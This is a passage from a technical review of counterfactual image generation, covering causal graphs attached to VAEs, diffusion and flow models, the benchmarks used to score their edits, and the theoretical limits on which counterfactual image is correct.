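| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that are usually active with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the causal graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage in colour over features that are usually active with red is not statistically significant, but using the graph destroyed fewer objects. The gap in colour was larger on two other models, FLUX.1[dev] (81.9 against 62.7 per cent) and SD3.5-medium (65.7 against 41.4). All 30 attempts to produce a blue strawberry destroyed the fruit, presumably because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

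This is good evidence that the associations of "stop sign" contribute to the error, but the graph is far from complete. Transcoder features explain only 46 per cent of the input to image features, and errors account for another 30 per cent. The graphs also leave out the model's last 41 blocks. In the colour test, the researchers multiplied activations by −80, although a transcoder feature's activation is never negative in normal use. This put the network in the kind of state that Grant and colleagues warn about, which may explain some of the destroyed objects. The case studies came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they show what the method can find but don't measure how often it succeeds.

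### Testing from outside with altered laws of nature

Outsiders often can't access a commercial model's activations, so they can only vary the prompt. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) does this with CF-World, a benchmark of 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each scenario has three prompts. The first describes a scene under the usual laws. The second changes a law and states what should be visible. The third changes the law but leaves the model to infer the result. For example, the second prompt might state that gravity pulls sideways and a dropped ball flies to the left, while the third would mention only the new direction of gravity.

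Two AI judges, Qwen3-VL and Gemini-3-Pro, scored the images from 0 to 1. These are the results for six of the 14 models, with Qwen3-VL's score first:

| Model | Usual laws | Altered, result stated | Altered, result left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
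| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.67 |

Every model did worse under altered laws, and worse still when it had to infer the result. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the first drop, because a model's altered images automatically got zero if its ordinary image scored below 0.5. Qwen3-VL was also told to look for flaws in the altered images but not in the ordinary ones. Gemini-3-Pro had milder instructions, and its scores still dropped for all 14 models, so the drop is probably real.

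Lei and colleagues suspect that the models rely on familiar patterns in their training data, and they ran three further tests on the ten open models. Rare pairs of concepts scored 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for common pairs. Replacing the names of objects or attributes with descriptions raised scores by 0.01 to 0.09, though the smaller gains are no larger than the variation between random seeds. In the third test, which used simple symbolic scenes, Qwen-Image scored 0.40 under both real and altered rules, and FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 and 0.52. These two models apparently have trouble drawing the consequences of any rule, so reliance on familiar patterns can't be the whole explanation.

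A high score doesn't show how a system produced the image either. BAGEL-CoT, which reasons before it draws, scored almost twice as high as BAGEL when the prompt left out the result. Once the reasoning has described the outcome, the image generator only has to follow that description. The score may therefore reflect knowledge of gravity only in the text-processing part of the system.

Prompts can show that a model fails and suggest why, but several internal faults can produce the same picture. If a model is asked for a white stop sign and draws a red one, it may have lost the word "white" early on, "stop sign" may have outweighed "white", or a later layer may have restored the usual colour. Rewording the prompt changes the input to all of these stages at once. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the associations of "stop sign" without changing the prompt, so they could attribute much of the error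 to those associations.

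## Hierarchical autoencoders and diffusion models with a causal graph

Mazur and colleagues had to trace a causal graph inside a finished image generator, feature by feature. Most recent systems for counterfactual images avoid that work by using two models. A small causal model computes what the attributes should be after an intervention, and a large image network generates a picture with those attributes. The image network can be almost any strong generator, which has made the pictures much more realistic. But the causal graph covers only the attributes, not how the network turns them into pixels.

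### A causal model that stops at the attributes

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker set out this design in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*. Each attribute has its own equation, implemented as a normalising flow, a network that can run in either direction. Running it backwards recovers the attribute's noise exactly. The image is the last variable in the graph. A VAE generates it from the attributes and two kinds of noise: a code z for the broad content, and a separate value per pixel for whatever the decoder misses.

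In the version they tested, the counterfactual image has a simple formula:

new image = original + μ(z, new attributes) − μ(z, old attributes),

where μ is the decoder's output. An ordinary VAE would return μ(z, new attributes), blur included. Here the decoder supplies only the change, and fine detail carries over from the original. An empty change returns the original exactly, because the two decoder terms cancel.

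The formula can also leave traces of the old attribute. Suppose a moustache hair makes a pixel black (0), and the blurry decoder outputs 0.3 for that pixel with the moustache and 0.8 without. The edited pixel is then 0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, a grey mark where there should be skin.

Pawlowski and colleagues compared three versions of the model on Morpho-MNIST, where thicker strokes are also brighter and the correct counterfactuals can be computed. The task was to thicken the strokes of a given digit by a fixed amount.

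| Version | Fit to the data (higher is better) | Reconstruction error | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes don't affect the image | −5,925 | 4.50 | 41.6 |
| Attributes affect the image but not each other | −5,527 | 4.26 | 31.8 |
| Full graph | −5,693 | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The last two versions use the same kind of image network and differ only in whether the causal graph includes an arrow from thickness to brightness. Including the arrow cut the counterfactual error nearly in half, yet the version without it had the better overall fit and the lower reconstruction error. Choosing between them on those two scores would therefore have favored the version with less accurate counterfactuals.

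They also applied the method to brain scans, with a graph over age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the brain. Raising a person's age slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognisable. Nobody can check such an image directly, although the researchers suggest comparing it with a scan of the same person taken some years later. The graph explains why changing the age enlarged the ventricles, but not how the decoder draws them. The researchers also warn that using black-box networks as causal mechanisms makes it harder to know whether a model has found the true mechanisms.

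### Codes in layers

The 2020 system was difficult to train, so its developers set the pixel noise close to zero. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this incidentally made the VAE behave almost like an invertible network, and that it partly explains why new images drawn from random codes looked poor. They replaced it with a hierarchical VAE, which has a stack of codes instead of one. The decoder starts from a coarse grid and adds detail layer by layer:

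hᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ + fᵢ(zᵢ, attributes).

Here hᵢ is the unfinished picture at layer i, zᵢ is that layer's code, and h₁ is the same size as the finished image. Large shapes and fine texture no longer have to fit into one small code. The encoder recovers a code for every layer, and the counterfactual reuses them all.

In a second design, the codes depend on the attributes, so changing an attribute can affect the image directly or through the codes. For images of digits, the direct route changed the requested attribute and kept the handwriting. Adding the route through the codes generally made the attribute more accurate but was more likely to change the handwriting.

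When the researchers changed which digit an image showed, a classifier recognised the new digit 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83.2 per cent for the 2020 system. (The older system reached 97.9 per cent with a different training setting, but its brightness errors grew.)

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found a subtler problem on medical images. An image network may respond well to attributes when it generates new images but barely respond when the codes come from an existing one, probably because those codes already contain information about the old attributes. They fine-tuned the network on random interventions until separate predictors could identify the new attributes in its images, with a constraint that kept its fit to ordinary images from getting worse. On brain scans, the error in a requested brain volume fell from about 64 to 25 millilitres. On chest X-rays, the score for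 a requested change of disease rose from 0.72 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

However, the same predictors guided the fine-tuning and produced these scores, so the network may have learned to make changes that improve the scores without showing a realistic disease. Later comparisons on faces support this concern. *Causal-Adapter* reports artefacts that it attributes to this fine-tuning, and another team found that the hierarchical VAE sometimes changed the contrast of the whole photograph instead of the requested attribute.

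### Running a diffusion model backwards

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, the program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where αₜ falls from about 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to estimate ε from the mixture, the step number and, if there are any, the attributes. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and takes many small steps. At each one, it estimates the noise, works out what clean image that estimate implies, and mixes the two again at a slightly lower noise level.

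A common variant called DDIM adds no fresh randomness at each step, so the program can also run the steps in reverse to recover the noise from an image. This process, called inversion, serves as the abduction step. Suppose a pixel of a noisy image is 1.0, αₜ is 0.36 and the network estimates the noise as 0.5. The clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1.0. At the next level, where α is 0.64, the pixel becomes 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. With the same noise estimate, the reverse step leads from 1.1 back to 1.0. But in the reverse step the network receives 1.1 instead of 1.0 as input, and if it now estimates the noise as 0.6, the result is 1.035. Smaller steps reduce this error but do not eliminate it.

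Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, used inversion as the abduction step of a causal model. Their first method, spatial abduction, inverts the image with its old attributes, computes the new attributes from the graph, and uses them to generate an image from the same noise. The recovered noise mainly records the layout of the picture, so features such as hairstyle can change in the new image. To limit this, their second method, semantic abduction, adds an encoder whose code stays fixed and goes into the network at every step.

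### Why stronger guidance changes the person

Diffusion models often respond too weakly to the requested attributes. The usual remedy, called guidance, exaggerates the difference that the attributes make:

estimate = ε(none) + ω · (ε(attributes) − ε(none)).

Here ε(none) is the network's noise estimate without attributes, and ω is the strength of the guidance. If the estimates for one pixel are 0.4 without attributes and 0.5 with them, ω = 1 gives 0.5, the value used in inversion, and ω = 3 gives 0.7. Guided generation therefore does not retrace the path back to the original image, even when no attribute has changed, and over many steps the skin, hair and background can all change.

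Rasal and colleagues measured this on 64 × 64 images of celebrity faces. In the table, F1 is an accuracy score with a maximum of 100. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing features from a trained network, and a lower score means the images look more alike.

| Method | Glasses edit, F1 | Error after an empty change | Difference made by the edit, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, no guidance | 94.1 | 0.034 | 0.119 |
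| Spatial, ω = 2 | 99.1 | 0.130 | 0.171 |
| Spatial, ω = 3 | 99.3 | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| Semantic, no guidance | 93.3 | 0.007 | 0.077 |
| Semantic, ω = 2 | 96.9 | 0.130 | 0.096 |
| Semantic, ω = 3 | 97.7 | 0.174 | 0.107 |

With semantic abduction, a guidance of 2 raised F1 by less than four points but made the empty-change error almost 19 times as large. A third method, dynamic abduction, adjusts the "no attributes" input at each step to pull the guided path back towards the inverted one. It preserved hair, skin tone and backgrounds better, but in the published examples the researchers tuned it separately for each photograph.

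Diffusion was not better on every measure. On Morpho-MNIST, after an intervention that changed nothing, the hierarchical VAE's error was 0.008 per cent of the pixel range, against 0.94 per cent for the diffusion model using semantic abduction with mild guidance. The diffusion model produced the requested digit more often, 97.7 per cent of the time against 95.3 per cent for the VAE.

The very small causal model for the faces has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth, and for a smile edit Rasal and colleagues set both labels to the same value. The graph doesn't connect smiling to hair or glasses, but early smile edits sometimes removed both because the image network had learned the correlations in the photographs. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the network four more labels (male, lipstick, bald and hat) and holding them fixed.

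They also trained a larger version on breast X-rays to remove the triangular and circular skin markers that some cancer classifiers have learned to rely on. The model removed 95 per cent of the triangles and 92 per cent of the circles. This edit is useful, but it hardly depends on the causal graph, which treats the markers, breast density and cancer as independent.

### A causal model attached to Stable Diffusion

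Rasal and colleagues trained their image networks for each dataset. *Causal-Adapter*, by Tong and colleagues, instead attaches a causal model to Stable Diffusion, a pretrained text-to-image system, and leaves that system's weights unchanged. It has three parts:

1. A small equation for each attribute computes its value from its parents and adds noise. These equations learn from the attribute labels, not from the pictures.
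2. Each attribute value becomes a vector that takes the place of a word in the prompt. An extra training loss pushes the vectors for different attributes apart.
3. The adapter, a smaller copy of the network that removes the noise, receives the attributes and sends corrections to the original network.

To edit a photograph, the program inverts it, changes an attribute, recomputes the attributes it affects and generates a new image. An optional step called attention guidance confines the edit to the parts of the image that respond to the changed attributes.

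On CelebA, Tong and colleagues used a graph in which age and sex affect beards and baldness:

| | Hierarchical VAE | Causal-Adapter | With attention guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age edit, F1 | 65.4 | 58.5 | 57.1 |
| Sex edit, F1 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Beard edit, F1 | 44.1 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Baldness edit, F1 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 51.4 |
| Empty change, LPIPS | 0.122 | 0.017 | – |
| FID | 35.7 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
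| Minimality (CLD, lower is better) | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.301 |

Realism improved far more than control did. On brain scans, too, the FID fell from 74.7 to 9.1, while the errors in the requested volumes stayed the same or fell only slightly. Attention guidance probably lowered the FID partly by changing less of each photograph, since all four edits succeeded less often with it.

Tong and colleagues also compared Causal-Adapter with semantic abduction at ω = 2. For the glasses edit, Causal-Adapter had an F1 of 99.3 against 96.9, and its error after undoing the edit was 0.049 against 0.185. The choice of ω = 2 somewhat favors Causal-Adapter, because semantic abduction without guidance had an undo error of 0.048, although its F1 was only 93.3.

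The pendulum drawings from CausalVAE allow a clearer test of what the graph contributes. When Tong and colleagues moved the light, the error in the length of the shadow was 0.235 with no graph, 0.104 with a wrong graph and 0.051 with the right one. So the graph does improve the edits, although the wrong graph did about as well as the right one on most of the other measurements. Tong and colleagues point out that a user can swap in a different graph without retraining the diffusion network. This means that the graph can't be an explanation of that network, since it only determines which attribute values go in.

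The image network can even produce images that contradict the graph. When Tong and colleagues forced the shadow into a new position, the graph kept the pendulum's angle the same, because shadows don't move pendulums. In the images, however, the error in the pendulum's angle was 0.259, compared with 0.014 when they set the angle itself. In every training picture the shadow fell where optics dictates, so the network may have moved the pendulum to match the new shadow. The network that measured the angle may also have been inaccurate on such unusual pictures. CausalDiffAE, an earlier diffusion system, had a pendulum error of only 0.034 in this test but was less accurate about the shadow's position.

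Similarly, in the simplest version of the adapter, giving a woman a beard also made her features more masculine, although the graph has no arrow from beards to sex. The extra losses on the attribute vectors largely fixed this in the published examples, without changing the graph.

### Chest X-rays from an adapted generator

Hospitals rarely have enough labelled images to train a large generator. Xing and colleagues therefore adapt a pretrained one, which they call specialisation. Their model, RadCF, applies flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to compressed images. The network learns the direction of travel at each point on a straight line between an image and random noise. Following these directions from noise generates an image, and the process can be reversed to recover an image's noise.

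Adapting the flow network requires training 24 million added weights, compared with 766 million weights when training it from scratch. When the new X-rays came from different scanners, the researchers also retrained the 84-million-weight network that compresses the images. With 5 per cent of the new collection, the adapted model succeeded in 99 per cent of edits to the X-ray view, compared with 68 per cent for a model trained from scratch on the same images.

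They compared RadCF with three other designs. These are the results for adding or removing fluid around the lungs, where KID is a measure of realism similar to FID:

| Method | Edit succeeded | Error after undoing the edit, LPIPS | KID × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | 99% | 0.246 | 12.8 |
| Diffusion | 34% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Flow matching on pixels | 50% | 0.034 | 1.2 |
| RadCF | 66% | 0.039 | 0.8 |

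The hierarchical VAE's edits passed the checking network almost every time, but its X-rays were by far the least realistic. This would be expected if the VAE had learned to exploit such networks. RadCF's images were the most realistic, but a third of its edits failed. Compression also adds error. When no change was requested, RadCF's error was 0.017, compared with 0.011 for flow matching on pixels.

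A second experiment gives some idea of the drawbacks of adding structured attributes to an existing generator. RadEdit, a text-to-image model for X-rays, can edit fluid if a user marks the region to change. Xing and colleagues replaced its text input with attribute values, so users no longer had to mark a region. Success rose from 57 to 68 per cent, but KID worsened from 1.08 to 1.40 and the error after an empty change rose from 0.027 to 0.061. The original version had an advantage on these last two measures because marking a region protected the rest of the image.

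They also built Causal-Adapter on RadEdit. This version did worse than their own adaptation on all four edits, and its edits to a patient's sex succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for theirs. Causal-Adapter's near-perfect sex edits on celebrity faces evidently don't carry over to every generator.

Most of these tests change one attribute and keep the others at their recorded values, so the arrows between attributes don't affect the result. The tests use only the causal model's assumption that the attributes act directly on the image with no hidden common causes, which Xing and colleagues say real data probably violate. Their method also changes the generator's weights, so even a perfect edit would be evidence about the adapted generator rather than the original.

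### Counterfactuals without inversion

All of these diffusion and flow systems recover noise from the photograph before they redraw it. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether this step is necessary. They distinguish abduction, which recovers the noise of a stated causal model, from inversion, which finds any noise that makes a generator reproduce the image. The two are the same if the image network was trained as part of the causal model, but they may differ if the network is pretrained and frozen, and inversion then does not guarantee a correct counterfactual. A VAE returns a code, a diffusion model returns a noise map, and semantic abduction returns both, so the recovered values are "properties of the model rather than of the images".

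They call the step that redraws the image a "transport". They prove that if two transports both produce the requested attributes exactly, any score that depends only on the attributes is the same for both, so such scores can't show which transport kept the right person in the image.

Their alternative uses FlowEdit, an existing editing method for flow models. At each noise level, the program adds noise to the original image, asks the network for its direction of travel under the old and the new attributes, and moves the image by the difference. If the directions are 0.5 and 0.7, the image moves in proportion to 0.2. If no attribute has changed, the difference is zero and the image stays exactly as it was. (*CounterFlow* (2026) also moves images without going through noise, but it goes directly from one class to another, to explain classifiers.)

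Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared the two transports on CelebA with the same frozen network, Stable Diffusion 3:

| Edit | F1, inversion | F1, no inversion | LPIPS from original, inversion | LPIPS from original, no inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Sex | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Baldness | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

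The age edit is the most informative because it succeeded about equally often with and without inversion. Without inversion, the faces stayed much closer to the originals, and the FID was 10.8 instead of 33.1. The baldness edit mostly failed without inversion, so its low LPIPS only means that the edit changed little in the images.

The results differed for a smaller network that the researchers trained themselves. With the same compute, the method without inversion succeeded more often on all four edits and stayed closer to the original on three. But this network gave many different people similar faces, and neither score reflected this.

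In a test on 273 brain scan images from 91 people, the goal was to enlarge the ventricles. The method with inversion produced 82 per cent of the requested increase, compared with 47 per cent for the method without it. However, inversion gave unstable results on 15 images, while the other method gave none. Both methods used the same frozen network and the same target ventricle volumes, so the causal model gives no reason to prefer one method's scan over the other's.

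The results with and without inversion differed most when the researchers made the change and then reversed it. The LPIPS was 0.435 with inversion and 0.047 without. They present this as confirmation of their proof, but the proof covers an empty change, not an edit followed by its reversal. The method without inversion had also made a much smaller edit, which is easier to undo.

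## Realism and causal correctness compared

The developers of these systems mostly tested them on different images with different causal graphs, so their scores are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, by Melistas and colleagues, used the same graphs to test three kinds of image network: a VAE, a hierarchical VAE and a GAN with an encoder. A small invertible network computed each attribute in every test, so only the network that generates the image changed.

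The CelebA comparison uses two causal graphs. The simple one contains only smiling and glasses, with no arrow between them. In the complex one, age and sex affect beards and baldness. In the table, "drift" is the LPIPS distance between the original image and the result of ten consecutive edits that change no attributes.

| Images and graph | FID, VAE | FID, hierarchical VAE | FID, GAN | Drift, VAE | Drift, hierarchical VAE | Drift, GAN |
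|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST | 10.1 | 5.4 | 35.6 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.184 |
| CelebA, simple | 66.4 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 0.424 | 0.200 | 0.462 |
| CelebA, complex | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 0.412 | 0.240 | 0.490 |
| Brain scans | 278.2 | 74.7 | 113.7 | 0.384 | 0.156 | 0.323 |

The hierarchical VAE scored best in every comparison except FID on the complex face graph. There the GAN's faces were more realistic, but they differed twice as much from the originals, with different backgrounds and facial features that could make them look like other people.

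The GAN preserved the original image better than the plain VAE on brain scans, and about as well on faces after a single empty change. The VAE blurs an image but keeps its structure, while the GAN keeps the image sharp but changes its structure, including the grey and white matter in brain scans.

The GAN also had trouble changing one digit into another. A classifier recognised the requested digit in 97.2 per cent of the hierarchical VAE's images, 77.5 per cent of the VAE's and 45.1 per cent of the GAN's. On faces, the hierarchical VAE was best at changing age, beards and baldness, and the GAN was best at changing sex.

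This benchmark uses the same causal graph throughout, but the image networks came from different earlier papers and differ in design and training. ImageCFGen's GAN didn't converge on the digits or the brain scans, so Melistas and colleagues replaced it with other designs. The scores therefore rank particular implementations, and a better GAN might score much higher.

### Six generators on whole brains

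*Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three VAEs and three GANs using 4,578 three-dimensional scans from 1,511 people aged 55 to 96. Its causal graph has an arrow from the volume of each of seven brain regions to the scan, and no arrows between the regions. A segmentation program measured the volumes in the edited scans. The last column below gives the error in the requested volume, averaged over the seven regions, with volumes scaled from −1 to 1.

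| Model | Error after one empty change | After ten | FID | Error in requested volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.115 | 0.143 | 9.09 | 0.028 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.03 | 0.064 |
| VAE with a linear model of each region's effect | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.31 | 0.061 |
| GAN | 0.245 | 0.409 | 70.85 | 0.086 |
| GAN, encoder fine-tuned | 0.435 | 0.596 | 51.87 | 0.116 |
| HA-GAN, which works up from a low resolution | 0.175 | 0.175 | 8.15 | 0.054 |

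Here all three GANs preserved the original image less well than all three VAEs. Fine-tuning was meant to improve reconstruction but made it worse. HA-GAN did better than the other two GANs, with a slightly lower FID than the plain VAE and the second most accurate edits.

The hierarchical VAE's FID is almost perfect, but that is easier to achieve for a model that changes very little. The plain VAE produced blurry brains, yet its error in the requested volume was less than half as large. (These FIDs use a network trained on medical scans, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.)

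All six models also changed parts of the brain that were supposed to stay the same. For four of the seven regions, the volume was less accurate when it was supposed to stay the same than when the researchers requested a new value. Sun and colleagues attribute this to codes that mix the effects of different regions. The graph may also be partly responsible. A graph with no arrows between regions allows the frontal lobe to grow while every other volume stays the same. The skull may not have room for that, because the brain and its ventricles share a fixed space inside it, as Vishnubhatla and colleagues note in their own brain example.

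### How a useless model can pass the tests

Most of the tests in both comparisons come from Monteiro and colleagues. Besides composition and effectiveness, they include reversibility, which is the distance between the original image and the image produced by making a change and then undoing it. Logicians have proved that a system with all three properties computes the counterfactuals of some causal model, but that model may be the wrong one, as in the example of glasses and squinting.

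Monteiro and colleagues ran the tests on coloured digits and included two deliberately bad systems. One returns its input unchanged, and the other is a VAE that ignores the input and draws a new digit with the requested attributes.

| System | Error after empty change | Error after undoing a digit change | Requested digit recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5% |
| VAE that ignores its input | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
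| VAE | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.9 | 9.2 | 94.3% |

A model that returns its input unchanged gets perfect scores on two of the three tests, and one that ignores its input gets a nearly perfect score on the third. When the empty change was repeated ten times with the ordinary VAE, the error reached 17.4, so hardly anything of the original digit was left.

The GAN preserved the digits better than the VAE did in this test, probably because Monteiro and colleagues trained the GAN with a penalty for altering an image when no change was requested. Poor preservation is therefore not inevitable in GANs.

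A correct model can also fail a reversibility test. In the toy model of moustaches, changing a man with a moustache into a woman removes the moustache, and changing the image back to a man restores it only 30 per cent of the time, because the woman's picture doesn't show that the man had one. Melistas and colleagues left reversibility out of their benchmark because such changes can't always be undone. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* omits composition instead, calling it ill-defined for diffusion models with guidance.

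*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether making several changes one at a time gives the same result as making them all at once. A program that returns its input unchanged also passes this test.

Effectiveness scores depend on the judge. In one experiment, Monteiro and colleagues trained judges on digits whose colour almost always matched the digit. The judges' accuracy fell from 99.2 to 90.7 per cent, and resampling the training images to weaken the link raised it to 96.7, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Rare attributes are a bigger problem. After edits to age or beards in the Melistas benchmark, the F1 score for baldness was below 0.06 for all three models. Melistas and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of bald people in the training data. With scores that low, it is hard to tell whether the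 errors are in the generated faces or in the judge's predictions.

Adversarial examples can also fool the classifier used to judge edited images, and *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that they can score well on closeness and realism too. The paper's check is to blur the edited image slightly and run the classifier again. If the new prediction disappears, the edit was probably adversarial.

On Morpho-MNIST, a program can compute the true counterfactual, so generated images can be checked against it. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo did this in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, comparing their own system with the hierarchical VAE of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues. The hierarchical VAE had a composition error of 0, and the new system's was slightly above 0. But in a mixed test of changes to thickness and brightness, the hierarchical VAE's squared error from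 the true images was almost four times as high (0.0139 against 0.0036).

### Where the realism goes

To find out whether causal structure makes images worse, researchers would have to add or remove it while keeping the rest of the generator the same. Few have done this. These comparisons come closest:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed | Image quality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger | Networks that start as BigGAN | Texture or background loss removed | IS rises from 130 to 196–198 | Factors no longer separate |
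| Melistas and colleagues | Each network's architecture | Simple face graph replaced by complex one | FID: VAE 66 to 59, hierarchical VAE 22 to 36, GAN 32 to 28 | Different edits, not comparable |
| Monteiro and colleagues | One trained hierarchical VAE | 8 codes recovered from the photograph instead of 42 | Empty-change error rises from 3.7 to 20.9 | F1 for smiles rises from 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Xing and colleagues | RadEdit | Attributes replace text and a marked region | KID × 100 worsens from 1.08 to 1.40 | Success rises from 57% to 68% |
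| Vishnubhatla and colleagues | Frozen Stable Diffusion 3 | No inversion | FID improves from 33.1 to 10.8 | F1 for age stays about the same |

The choice of backbone seems to matter more for image quality than the graph. With the complex face graph, *Causal-Adapter*, which uses Stable Diffusion, had an FID of 8.2, far lower than any of the three networks in the Melistas benchmark. Much of the poor quality of the early causal generators was probably due to the limits of image generators at the time. A larger graph doesn't reliably make images worse. Two of the three benchmark networks had a better FID with the complex graph, although the requested edits also differed.

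A fixed rule for composing the image can hurt or help. CGN's rule leaves no proper place for shadows. The VAEs in the Melistas benchmark also use a fixed rule, but unlike CGN, they start from a real image. Their rule rescales and shifts the original pixels, and Melistas and colleagues credit it with preserving fine detail.

CGN also forces its parts to be independent, and Sauer and Geiger's experiment couldn't distinguish the effect of this independence from the effect of the composing rule. Keeping the three parts separate and replacing only the rule with a trained network would help isolate the rule's effect.

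Extra losses can reduce image quality. CausalBEGAN's label losses produced misshapen faces, and the hierarchical VAE failed on faces of 256 × 256 pixels. Melistas and colleagues suspect that the VAE failed because of the additional training that makes it respond to attributes, since the judges' gradients may not guide so many pixels accurately.

But Wu, McConnell and Iriondo found that extra losses can also help. They kept the architecture fixed and added a discriminator that evaluates counterfactual images during training, which reduced the errors. In long runs, however, the generator began to exploit the discriminator. It produced nonsensical images when the requested brightness was far from the original, because such combinations had been rare in the discriminator's training and it couldn't detect bad ones. A second loss, which requires the encoder to recover a similar code from the original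 and the edited image, largely prevented this. It reduced the error in the mixed test from 0.47 to 0.36.

Recovering the noise creates a different conflict, between preserving the original image and changing it as intended. In the experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, recovering all 42 groups of codes kept the face but made the smile harder to change. Recovering only 8 groups changed the smile more reliably but lost much more of the original. Inversion in diffusion models also adds errors. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as smoothing and a loss of fine detail, which is tolerable at low resolution. Wu and Wang (2025), in *The Causal Round Trip*, propose a diffusion model with exactly reversible steps to remove these errors. These problems can't explain the flaws in images from CausalGAN or CGN, since neither system recovers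 noise from a photograph.

Finally, some of the lost realism may come from the scores. For a single feature, FID is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Suppose FID used a single feature that is 1 for men and 0 for women. In CelebA, 42 per cent of the faces are male, so the feature's mean is 0.42 and its standard deviation is 0.49. After do(Male = 1), the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0. Even if every picture is flawless, the score is 0.58² + 0.49² ≈ 0.58 instead of 0. With several features, FID also compares how they vary together, so women with moustaches worsen the score however well the generator draws them. The IS has a similar problem with CGN's recombined objects. A fairer reference set would contain real images with the attributes that the intervention should produce, but no such photographs exist for the most interesting interventions.

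### What a causal graph leaves undecided

Better networks and better scores wouldn't determine the correct counterfactual image. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved two results about this in *Counterfactual Image Editing*. They assume that labelled features, such as age and hair colour, cause the image together with unlabelled noise, and that the labels can be read off the image without error.

An extension of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem to images shows that images and labels alone almost never determine what an image would have looked like after a change.

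The second result is that knowing the true graph isn't enough either. The graph does settle some questions. For example, if age has no arrow to sex, making a man older must leave him male. But the graph doesn't determine how age affects unlabelled features, such as wrinkles, or how a labelled effect would have changed for a particular person.

Pan and Bareinboim's example is grey hair. Suppose 20 per cent of young people and 40 per cent of old people have it, and we want to age a young man whose hair isn't grey. Out of 100 people like him in other respects, 80 have no grey hair when young. There are two extreme possibilities:

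- All 20 who are grey when young stay grey. To reach 40, another 20 of the 80 must turn grey, which is 25 per cent.
- All 20 lose their grey hair. Then 40 of the 80 must turn grey, which is 50 per cent.

Any answer from 25 to 50 per cent is consistent with the graph and the data. An editor that ages the face but leaves the hair unchanged gives 0 per cent, which is outside that range and therefore wrong.

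Pan and Bareinboim therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. The user lists the features that matter. A generator is "counterfactually consistent" for those features if it matches the observed images and labels, and its counterfactual probabilities for the listed features stay within the possible range. They prove that any model with the right graph and a perfect fit to the data meets this standard. This is useful, but it falls far short of guaranteeing the right picture, since a generator that is consistent only for age and sex may return an image of a completely different man.

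Stronger assumptions can narrow the range to one answer. One common assumption is that a variable always rises with its noise. For grey hair, this means assuming that nobody loses it with age, which gives a probability of 25 per cent. As Vishnubhatla and colleagues explain, *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* extends the idea to whole images by restricting how the image network is trained. The answer is then unique, but it can be wrong if the assumption is false. In the model that Pan and Bareinboim used for their example, the true probability is 40 per cent, not the 25 per cent that the usual assumption would give.

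The researchers who built ANCM compared it with CGN and DEAR on images of coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. Higher digits were more often red, because of a hidden common cause, and were less likely to have a bar. Turning a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should keep it red and remove the bar with a probability between 66 and 100 per cent. In four runs of each method, only ANCM's estimates were within this range. CGN kept the colour but never removed the bar, because it can't represent an effect of the digit on the bar. DEAR often changed the colour because it assumes no hidden common causes. A picture of a red 6 with a bar may look realistic, so a realism score wouldn't reveal CGN's mistake.

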